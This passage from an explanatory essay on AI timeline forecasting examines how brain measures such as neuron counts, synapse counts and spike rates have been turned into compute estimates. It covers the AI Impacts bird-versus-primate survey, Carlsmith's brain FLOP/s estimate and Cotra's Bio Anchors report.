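A pilot version had eight categories. Twelve workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, completed it, and so did a panel of six that included McCaslin, Paul Christiano and the AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace. The final version had four categories: tool use, navigation and choice of shelter, social dynamics, and care of young.

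For the final version, McCaslin recruited 104 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded those who had poorly understood the instructions. McCaslin reports 77 remaining participants in the study's methods section but 83 in its summary, and does not explain the difference.

The survey didn't require raters to know anything about animals. In defence of lay judgement, AI Impacts cites research on how well people judge each other's intelligence. Spouses' ratings correlated at 0.6 with test scores, and ratings by strangers who had watched a short video of the person reading aloud correlated at 0.38. But people have far more practice judging each other than judging owl monkeys, so these results may not carry over to the survey.

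Using behaviour in the wild has better support. In a 2011 study, Reader and colleagues counted published reports of behaviour such as tool use and social learning across many primate species, and these counts correlated at 0.7 with performance on laboratory tests. They did not rely on impressions from written summaries, though.

### Results

This table gives the difference between average scores. A positive number means that the first animal scored higher.

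| Category | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.1 (p = 0.79) | No tool use in either | 3.7 (p < 0.001) | 3.6 (p < 0.001) |
| Navigation and shelter | 1.0 (p < 0.01) | 1.0 (p < 0.01) | −0.5 (p = 0.29) | −0.5 (p = 0.15) |
| Social dynamics | −0.8 (p = 0.06) | −0.9 (p < 0.01) | 0.6 (p = 0.16) | 0.5 (p = 0.19) |
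| Care of young | 0.1 (p = 0.83) | Not measured | Not measured | −0.4 (p = 0.27) |

The raters considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence, and navigation the weakest. With the categories weighted by importance, the squirrel monkey and the macaw scored higher than the owl monkey and the grey parrot. Neither the birds nor the monkeys did better as a group. The pilot panel mostly agreed, ranking the owl monkey last and the squirrel monkey slightly ahead of the macaw.

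AI Impacts concluded that the survey weakly supported the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar cognitive abilities. It also found no sign that either brain design was greatly superior.

### Brain mass against neuron count

Brain mass and neuron count both predict the win for the larger-brained pair, so it does not help a forecaster choose between them. The useful comparisons are between animals with the same number of neurons. The squirrel monkey's brain is about 1.5 times as heavy as the macaw's, and the owl monkey's is 1.8 times as heavy as the grey parrot's, so mass predicts that the monkeys win both comparisons, while neuron count predicts two ties.

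Averaged across categories, the monkeys and parrots scored almost the same, with the monkeys ahead by 0.1 points or less in each comparison. The monkeys scored a point higher on navigation in both comparisons, and the parrots scored almost a point higher on social dynamics. The squirrel monkey and macaw scored the same on tool use and care of young.

These ties are weak evidence for neuron count, because a survey that could not detect differences in intelligence would also produce them. The comparisons between two monkeys or two parrots help test for this, since in each pair one animal has both the heavier brain and more neurons, and so should be rated more intelligent by either measure. Outside tool use, none of those five differences was statistically significant, and three favoured the animal with the smaller brain. If raters could not detect the effect of a doubling of neurons within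 the monkeys or within the parrots, there is little reason to think they would have noticed the effect of a brain 1.5 or 1.8 times as heavy.

The squirrel monkey and the macaw tied on tool use, which is the best evidence here for neuron count over brain mass. But the standard error was about 0.4, so the true difference could be nearly a point in either direction.

The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Every rater read the same summaries of four genera, all written by one person. A low p-value therefore means that people would reliably score one summary above another, not that the summaries described the animals fairly. More raters would have lowered the p-values without adding genera or making the summaries more accurate.

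Uneven research could explain the monkeys' lead on navigation, because McCaslin found little about how either parrot navigates. It explains the parrots' lead on social behaviour less convincingly, because primatologists had described monkey calls in much more detail than ornithologists had described parrot calls, which should have helped the monkeys.

### Unequal forebrains

The parrot and monkey in each pair have similar numbers of neurons in the whole brain, but probably not in the pallium. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports average ratios of pallial to cerebellar neurons that imply a parrot has about three times as many pallial neurons as a monkey with the same total. Individual species vary, so the gap in either pair could be much smaller.

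A forecaster who counts only pallial neurons should therefore expect the parrots to do better than the monkeys, but they did so only on social dynamics, not overall. If the ties were evidence against brain mass, they would also be evidence against pallial neurons and for including the cerebellum, but the survey is too insensitive to support either conclusion. The pilot panel ranked the grey parrot above the owl monkey, as pallial neuron counts predict, but the macaw slightly below the squirrel monkey, so its rankings do not settle the question either.

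### Tool use in the wild and in captivity

The larger-brained animals came out ahead only because of tool use. McCaslin found reports of it in wild squirrel monkeys and macaws but none in wild owl monkeys or grey parrots, so the raters were comparing a description of tool use with a statement that there was none. AI Impacts acknowledges that this may have inflated the difference. It also says the smaller-brained animals probably do some similar problem-solving that observers overlooked.

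The reports may also be missing because owl monkeys and grey parrots are warier of unfamiliar objects, which gives them fewer chances to find a use for one. They have also been studied less in the wild than squirrel monkeys, though so have macaws. Researchers had already seen grey parrots use tools in captivity. McCaslin followed the usual convention of treating tool use as absent until someone reports it, and advised readers who disagreed to treat the two animals' scores as lower bounds.

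Later work shows how unreliable that convention can be. Bastos, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of self-care tooling and phylogenetic modeling*, searched YouTube for parrots using tools and found 17 species in which the scientific literature had not reported tool use. This raised the number of known tool-using parrot species from 11 to 28. The additions include the timneh parrot, which belongs to the same genus as the grey parrot. The team estimated that about 26 more species are undocumented tool users, based on the species' relatedness, brain size, diet and research coverage.

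All the videos showed pets scratching themselves, most often with a moulted feather. This is less impressive than what McCaslin found in the larger-brained animals, which used tools either routinely or in impressively novel ways. The videos also don't show whether grey parrots use tools in the wild. But they make it hard to trust a score based on the absence of reports, and if tool use is excluded, the survey shows no advantage for the larger-brained pair.

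### Later comparisons of macaws and grey parrots

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. The comparison of feeding innovation among 99 bird species, excluding owls, is a much larger test of whether neuron count matters, but it included no primates.

In laboratory studies comparing grey parrots with macaws, the birds with larger brains do not consistently perform better. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes a task in which a bird could take a treat within reach or wait for a better one to arrive on a rotating disc. Grey parrots waited up to 50 seconds, longer than any of the three macaw species tested. The experimenters thought differences in social life or relative brain size might explain this, but said too little was known to be sure.

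In another experiment, the same four species could take food immediately or choose a token to exchange for better food. All of them generally chose the option that got them better food, although two of the macaw species did so less often when the token could be exchanged only for medium-value food. About half the grey parrots sometimes chose a token even when it got them nothing better than the food on offer.

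These tasks measure self-control and economic choice more than general intelligence, and none of the macaws belonged to the blue-and-yellow species whose neurons researchers had counted. The results are still a reason to doubt that having twice as many neurons reliably makes one parrot cleverer than another.

### What readers inferred about AI

In *Neurons And Intelligence*, a March 2019 post on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander stressed that birds with many neurons had outscored primates with few. He was referring to the macaw and the owl monkey, a comparison that could be a better test than the matched pairs. Among the animals whose neurons researchers counted, the macaw had the heavier brain, so mass also predicts that it wins. But in the larger samples both species' brains weigh about 17 g, so mass predicts a tie and only neuron count favours the macaw.

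The macaw scored 3.6 points higher on tool use and 1.4 higher on social dynamics, while the owl monkey scored 1.5 higher on navigation. The last two differences nearly cancel out, so the macaw's lead comes almost entirely from tool use.

Alexander concluded that AI developers have no particular reason to copy the columns of the primate cortex, since birds do as well with a different structure. Alexander also concluded that if AI systems ever work the same way as animal brains, their abilities should grow roughly in proportion to computing power.

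The first claim is plausible, though it needs more support than this survey can give. The second does not follow from the survey, which compared only two brain sizes and used ratings with no natural unit, so we can't tell whether doubling the neurons doubled ability. McCaslin was more cautious, and wrote that even firm proof that the larger-brained animals were smarter would not be "a knock-down argument" that many brain designs are workable or that ability per neuron is equal.

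Equality within a factor of two might be good enough for AI forecasts, because estimates of the brain's computation span several orders of magnitude. Even a survey this crude would probably have revealed a tenfold advantage per neuron for one design. But this applies only to brains with about 1.5 to 3 billion neurons, and forecasters have to extrapolate to the human brain's 86 billion. AI Impacts notes that no bird brain has grown beyond the range of the smaller primates. The need to fly may be the only obstacle, or the bird design may stop working well at larger sizes.

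## Synapse counts and their conversion into computer operations

Scaling by neuron count treats a granule cell, with about four input synapses, as equal to a Purkinje cell, with at least 100,000, so many forecasters count synapses instead. A neuron in effect adds up the spikes it receives, each scaled by a synaptic weight, much as an artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs. A forecaster can therefore treat each spike arriving at a synapse as roughly one addition, and estimate the brain's computation as

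synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

Carlsmith found that counting spikes at synapses was the most common way to estimate the brain's computation, and listed nine examples published between 1989 and 2017. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. The nine estimates are not much stronger evidence than one would be, because they are all wrong if spikes at synapses are the wrong thing to count.

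### Estimating the number of synapses

A synapse is 200 to 500 nanometres across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to see it. They also need fresh tissue, because synapses start to decay soon after death. Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, so anatomists estimate the total using stereology, as they do for neurons, and scale up from the density in small samples.

The whole brain is usually estimated to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A standard neuroscience textbook reaches this range by multiplying 10^11 neurons by an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2×10^14. It starts from sampling studies of the neocortex, which estimate about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4×10^14 in total.

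AI Impacts had no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the neocortex, so it made two guesses about the whole brain. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, and if it has the same share of the synapses, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses only 44% of the brain's energy, and if that is its share of the synapses, the multiplier is 2.3.

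AI Impacts also noticed that Wikipedia gave a much higher total of 7×10^14 synapses, apparently by mistake. That figure came from multiplying 7,000 synapses per neuron, an average for the neocortex, by all 100 billion neurons in the brain.

The top of the textbook range, 10^15, has the same problem. If the cerebellum has only a few trillion synapses, the 17 billion neurons outside it would have to average almost 60,000 each, about eight times the neocortical figure. Even 3.2×10^14 looks too high. It leaves 1.8×10^14 synapses outside the neocortex, and nearly all of them would have to belong to the 0.7 billion neurons in neither the cortex nor the cerebellum. Those neurons would need about 250,000 synapses each, more than a Purkinje cell has. The total is probably closer to 2×10^14, unless human Purkinje cells have far more inputs than anatomists think or the cell counts missed many neurons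 deep in the brain.

### Reconstructions of human and mouse cortex

Two recent projects traced the cells and synapses in about a cubic millimetre of cortex. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, which surgeons had removed to reach the damaged area underneath. The team cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, photographed them with an electron microscope, and trained software to trace the cells and recognise the synapses.

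In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) did much the same with one mouse, after recording the activity of its neurons while it watched films. Cutting the block of brain tissue took 12 days of round-the-clock shifts, and photographing it took about six months.

The densities and the numbers of synapses per neuron in this table come from dividing the teams' totals.

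| | Human temporal cortex | Mouse visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.05 mm³ | 0.93 mm³ |
| Synapses found | 150 million | 524 million |
| Synapses per mm³ | about 140 million | about 560 million |
| Neurons per mm³ | about 15,000 | about 140,000 |
| Synapses per neuron | about 9,300 | about 4,000 |

(The mouse figures that involve neurons come from the larger part of the block, which has 337 million synapses and 84,035 separately traced neurons.)

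Hand checks of the human tissue showed that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire. In the mouse, it missed 11% of the synapses. These errors are small compared with the tenfold range for the whole brain.

The human sample gives a rough check on that range. Multiplying its synapse density by the volume of the cortex's grey matter, about 600,000 cubic millimetres, gives around 9×10^13 synapses. Multiplying its synapses per neuron by the 16.3 billion neurons in the cortex gives 1.5×10^14. The second figure is higher because the sample had fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than the cortex averages. The older estimate of 1.4×10^14 falls between the two, which gives it some support, but the sample is only one small piece of one person's brain. Shapson-Coe and colleagues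 could not rule out subtle effects of epilepsy or its treatment, though the tissue looked normal under a light microscope.

### Synapses per neuron in different species

By these counts, a neuron in human temporal cortex has more than twice as many synapses as one in mouse visual cortex. A forecaster who scaled up from a mouse by number of cortical neurons would therefore get less than half the estimate they would get by scaling by number of synapses. Scaling by cortical volume would give about four times the synapse-based estimate, because mouse cortex has many more synapses per cubic millimetre.

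The gap may be wider for particular kinds of cell, such as pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. According to the review *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, a pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of mouse cortex has about 7,000 excitatory and over 1,000 inhibitory synapses, and a human one has three to four times as many. The averages in the table are lower, possibly because they include other types of neuron.

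Macaque data contradict the idea that synapses per neuron simply rise from mouse to human. *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice*, a news release from UChicago Medicine, describes a comparison of 107 macaque neurons with 81 similar mouse neurons, all from visual cortex. The macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses. Gregg Wildenberg, one of the researchers, found this surprising because neuroscientists tend to assume that more connections per neuron make an animal smarter.

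*The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that mouse neurons have more synaptic contacts than neurons in the macaque's primary visual cortex but fewer than those in part of its prefrontal cortex. The number varies little between areas of the mouse cortex. A forecaster who estimated computation from synapse counts would therefore attribute more computation to a mouse neuron than to a macaque neuron if they compared only visual areas, but less if they compared frontal areas.

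The pattern is more regular among primates. Species with larger brains have sparser neurons, but synapses per cubic millimetre vary only about twofold in the areas that anatomists have compared. Synapses per neuron therefore rise with brain size, and the human figure is roughly what would be expected for a primate with a brain our size. Scaling from one primate to another by synapses thus gives much the same answer as scaling by cortical volume, which is close to what Moravec recommended. The choice of measure makes little difference between chimpanzees and humans, because scaling by cortical neurons or by brain mass also gives a factor between two and four.

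Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for crows or parrots, the animals for which it would matter most. A human has 8 or 9 times as many pallial neurons as a macaw. If each of the macaw's small, tightly packed neurons had half as many synapses as a human one, the human would have about 17 times as many synapses.

Synapses may not be equal units either. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review, reports that synapses from excitatory neurons in one deep layer of human temporal cortex have larger stores of transmitter than those studied in other species. Human synapses could therefore signal more reliably, or for longer, than mouse synapses.

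### Carlsmith's estimate

To turn a synapse count into FLOP/s, a forecaster needs to know how often spikes arrive. Carlsmith cites Lennie (2003), who estimated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the human cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body. Several older estimates used an average of about 100, which the energy supply makes almost impossible, although some neurons can fire faster than that.

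AI Impacts estimates that neurons in the human brain fire an average of 0.1 to 2 times a second, and Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings can miss them.

The remaining number is the FLOP per spike. In the simplest case, processing a spike means adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. It needs no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition doesn't have to be very precise. Most estimates of the information stored in a synapse's strength are about five bits or less. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

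Real synapses are more complicated. A spike's effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and whether it releases any transmitter at all is partly a matter of chance. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for the build-up and fading alone. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike covers this and leaves some room for other complications. The calculation is then

low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

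high: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s.

If the brain has about 2×10^14 synapses, the range shrinks to between 2×10^13 and 2×10^16. Carlsmith raises another reason to doubt the high end. Extra synapses make each spike use more energy, so a brain with 10^15 synapses may not have enough energy for one spike per neuron every second.

This budget covers only the arrival of spikes at synapses. A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires and change the synaptic weights as it learns. Carlsmith (2020) argues in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study, that the same range plausibly covers these too. The range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, and the upper figure is roughly enough for the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model of firing. The compute needed for learning is less certain, but some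 of the processes involved are slow, so a program might not have to compute them often. Carlsmith leaves out most other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue and signals from glia, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to the brain's abilities.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10^21. The arithmetic alone doesn't single out 10^15, and Carlsmith stresses that these are personal judgements about a very uncertain science.

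AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead converts synapses into traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can pass information around a large network. A synapse is like an edge, or link, in such a network, so the brain's TEPS is the number of spikes crossing synapses each second. The estimate is 0.18×10^14 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS, in line with Carlsmith's count of spikes.

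AI Impacts examined a few real computers, which performed about 600 FLOP for each graph edge they could traverse. At that ratio, the brain would match a computer with about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers build computers, with plenty of arithmetic capacity and comparatively slow communication, so it doesn't show that a spike does 600 FLOP of useful work.

### Choices that matter more than the count

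This table compares the effect of the synapse count with the effects of other choices.

| Choice | Effect on the FLOP/s estimate |
|---|---|
| 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14 | 10 times |
| 1 spike a second instead of 0.1 | 10 times |
| 100 spikes a second instead of 1 | 100 times |
| 100 FLOP per spike instead of 1 | 100 times |
| Updating each synapse every millisecond instead of at each spike | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
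| A deep network for every neuron, compared with a total of 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 million times |

Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a thousand steps per second, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Almost all of these updates add zero because no spike has arrived. An IBM simulation described by Carlsmith avoids them by updating its neurons every millisecond but its synapses only when a spike arrives.

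The higher figure therefore reflects a programming choice more than a property of the brain. It could still matter in practice, because ordinary AI hardware also spends much of its time multiplying by zero. Carlsmith considers this an engineering problem that newer chips can reduce.

### Dendritic computation

The deep-network figure of 2×10^21 FLOP/s comes from a disagreement about what neurons do. Most inputs reach a neuron on its branches, called dendrites. Two inputs that arrive together on a branch can have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. Simple models leave this out by treating dendrites as wires. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic ones presumably do something useful.

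Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested a reason why this might not add much computation. At the rates used earlier for the cerebellum, a simulated neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOP per time step. If the inputs are split among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the sum before passing it on, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more of these transformations than it has inputs, so on these figures they could multiply the total by at most about 11.

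The argument works well for a simulation that updates every input at every step, but it is weaker for a forecaster who counts FLOP only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each carry one spike a second receives an average of one spike per millisecond, and processing that spike takes 1 FLOP. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would take at least 100 FLOP, a hundredfold increase. Even so, the total for 10^11 neurons would be about 10^16 FLOP/s, within Carlsmith's range.

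Work by Beniaguev and colleagues suggests much larger computing requirements. Their artificial network needed seven layers to accurately reproduce a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effects are slow and depend on the local voltage. When they removed those effects from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

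This is suggestive, but there are good reasons to doubt that each neuron requires so much computation. The researchers expected that a smaller network might suffice. They also tried to predict the neuron's voltage and spikes to the millisecond, and the brain may not need such precision. Carlsmith points out that needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean that a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. Leaving out the cerebellum matters less, because the total falls only to about 3×10^20 FLOP/s, still thousands of times the top of Carlsmith's range.

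Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, teaching a single living neuron a task that such a network can learn, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

### Arguments for lower figures

A machine might also need far less than one operation for every spike at every synapse. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to carry overlapping signals. If the activity of a thousand neurons follows a few shared patterns, a program may be able to compute those patterns without simulating each neuron.

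Small circuits somewhat support this idea. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths could produce nearly the same rhythm. Carlsmith suggests that a program could probably generate the rhythm directly, without simulating neurons. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models fail to reproduce.

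Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't share. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on little energy, grow from a limited set of genes and use slow, unreliable parts, and each new design had to build on the previous one. Carlsmith adds that counting low-level activity in a human-made computer in a similar way would overestimate the FLOP/s the computer can perform.

Carlsmith finds these arguments more convincing than the ones for figures above 10^17. I would not be surprised if he were right, but none of these arguments includes a numerical estimate.

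### Disagreement and newer work

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed largely about where the burden of proof lies. Some wanted evidence before adding detail to simple models that have had some success, while others wanted evidence before leaving out any of the cell's complexity. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation (copying a brain's inner workings in software), participants judged that the necessary level of detail would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. These figures are all above Carlsmith's range, but emulation is a harder goal than matching what a brain can do. Both groups were also self-selected. Workshop attendees may favour detailed models, and Carlsmith suspects that the experts who agreed to talk leaned towards lower figures.

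Simulations of simple animals have not settled how to convert synapse counts into computer operations. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet as of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle was limited knowledge of what each neuron and connection does, rather than a lack of computing power.

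In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe worm models that now reproduce specific behaviours. They also describe simulations on large clusters of graphics chips that approach the scale of the human brain, using simplified neurons. They say it is still unresolved which biological details matter, so the newer work gives little reason to narrow Carlsmith's range.

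They also report that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than processing power. The synapse count matters more directly for memory, because a computer has to store every synaptic weight whether or not a spike arrives. Storing the weights for Eugene Izhikevich's simulation on the scale of the human brain would have taken about 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

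## The Bio Anchors report: how a brain estimate became a date

Bio Anchors, the best-known forecast of this kind, used Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s as a direct input. According to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, Open Philanthropy had asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra finished a draft in 2020 and labelled it a work in progress, but other forecasters soon relied on it. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) mention a survey on AI timelines that asked people which sources they deferred to. Only their own "inside view" was cited more often than Bio Anchors.

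Cotra first estimates how much training compute a transformative model would have needed with the algorithms of 2020, and then projects when a developer will be able to afford that much compute. She uses biology almost entirely in the first step.

### From a brain to a model

Cotra starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain and multiplies by ten, in case AI designs are less efficient than brains. The model therefore performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do what a person does in one second.

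The factor of ten is a judgement. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Cotra chose the favourable end of that range but allowed for an error of about three orders of magnitude either way, which is far larger than the tenfold disagreement over synapse counts or the fivefold effect of leaving out the cerebellum.

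Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. A typical network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it turns an input into an output. Cotra expected a transformative model to do this 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second, partly because a synapse receives a spike 0.1 to 2 times a second, and partly because people read about four words a second and take 100 to 250 milliseconds to react. These ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, and Cotra chose a central figure of 3×10^14.

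That number is close to the number of synapses in a human brain, but the match is weak evidence for the method. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is based largely on counting spikes at synapses. Cotra multiplied it by 10 and then divided by about 30, so the result was bound to be close to the synapse count.

### How much data the model needs

Cotra then estimates the training compute with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

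F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. The model has to learn from K × P^0.8 data points, where K is about 1,700. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point. Cotra took the exponent of 0.8 from experience with earlier networks. With this exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.

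One of Cotra's examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes it needs 3×10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse in size. A person typically needs several hours of play to learn a game well, but Cotra assumes an effective horizon of one hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. The formula gives 65 billion data points and 2×10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million at the price Cotra assumed for 2020. (The formula printed in the report has 10^11 where the parameter count should be, but the answer is right for 3×10^9.)

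For a model with 3×10^14 parameters, the formula gives about 6.5×10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. Even at one second per data point, training takes more than 10^30 FLOP.

Because the brain estimate sets both F and P, a brain estimate ten times too high makes the training compute estimate about 63 times too high (10 × 10^0.8). Leaving out the cerebellum's neurons would cut the brain estimate fivefold and the training compute estimate about eighteenfold.

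The DeepMind paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, which makes the exponent 1. Jacob Hilton, commenting on a 2022 post by nostalgebraist, calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would therefore need ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated. With the new exponent, a tenfold error in the brain figure becomes a hundredfold error in training compute.

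Finding a more efficient way to train networks pushes the forecast later because Cotra takes the model's size from the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs. A forecaster who started from a required level of performance would have moved the date earlier.

### Horizon length

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A model's prediction of the next word can be checked almost at once, so each data point takes about a second. A model learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could tell whether it had done well.

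The case for long horizons also rests on biology. Cotra thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that evolution had produced this ability by selecting among animals over whole lifetimes. Animal generations last months or years, so she took that as the default time needed to tell a good learner from a slightly better one.

But she also saw several ways around it. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results later, as adults do with children, or break a long task into short ones. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, yet OpenAI trained a strong player with a horizon of only about two minutes.

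One of Cotra's calculations assumes that developers spend a fixed share of the training data on one-second skills, the same share of what is left on ten-second skills, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. No neuron or synapse count could narrow this range, which spans a factor of about 150,000.

Cotra therefore treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Each covers three orders of magnitude, and together they run from one second to 32 years.

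### The six anchors

The six anchors are the three neural network hypotheses and three others. The last column of this table shows how much the training compute would rise if the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s were ten times higher. It uses Cotra's original exponent and ignores her later adjustment for compute that was already affordable.

| Anchor | Biological quantities | Median training FLOP | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher brain estimate |
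|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s and time to grow up | 10^28 | 5% | 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 10^31 | 20% | 63 times |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s, size of the genome and generation length | 3×10^33 | 10% | 10 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 3×10^34 | 30% | 63 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s and generation length | 10^38 | 15% | 63 times |
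| Evolution | Number of nematodes, their synapses and time since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | None directly |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor's compute would not be enough. In that case, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

Putting the central values into the formula gives 2×10^32, 2×10^35 and 2×10^38 FLOP for the three neural networks, 2 to 20 times the medians in the table. Cotra took the medians from full probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians.

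The lifetime anchor begins with the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already trained on about as much text as a person would read in 100 lifetimes. A child may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a rough sense of what a face looks like.

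The lifetime anchor's result, 10^27 FLOP, was low enough that several companies could have afforded a good part of its range in 2020. None of them had built transformative AI, and Cotra took this as evidence against low figures. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft player AlphaStar, and gave less weight to anything below 10^27. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

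Cotra's genome anchor keeps the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but replaces the parameter count with the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. The idea is that evolution selected among compact sets of instructions for building a brain, so developers might have to learn only a genome's worth of information over long horizons.

Cotra had a good argument against using genome size to estimate training cost. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the cost, training the video-game learner would have cost $2–3 million instead of $200 million, and someone would probably have done it. Genome size is also useless for comparing animals, since it ranks mice and people about equally.

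Bio Anchors bases its forecast mostly on synapses. Neuron counts serve only as a background check on Carlsmith's figure, and none of the six anchors uses brain mass.

### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is meant as a cautious upper estimate. It assumes that developers would need as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of animals, because their methods are no better than natural selection. Cotra calculated it in three steps:

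- **Time.** The first animals with neurons lived at least 600 million years ago. That is about 2×10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.
- **Population.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any moment. She used 10^21.
- **Computation per animal.** The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. At roughly one FLOP per second for each, that is about 10^4 FLOP/s.

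10^16 seconds × 10^21 nematodes × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Nematodes account for most of the total because there are so many of them. On Cotra's figures, all the people alive in 2020 performed about 7×10^24 FLOP/s, close to the nematodes' 10^25. But humans have existed for only a small fraction of evolutionary history, and for most of that time there were very few of them, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Including the other small animals that Cotra left out could raise the total somewhat.

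Scaling by neurons instead of synapses would make the total about 350 times higher. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* have about 25 synapses each, compared with a couple of thousand per neuron in a human brain. If Cotra had divided 10^15 FLOP/s by 86 billion neurons and given each nematode neuron an equal share, a nematode would perform about 3.5 million FLOP/s, and the total would be around 4×10^43 FLOP. Synapses seem the better choice, since a neuron with 25 inputs adds up far fewer signals than one with a couple of thousand.

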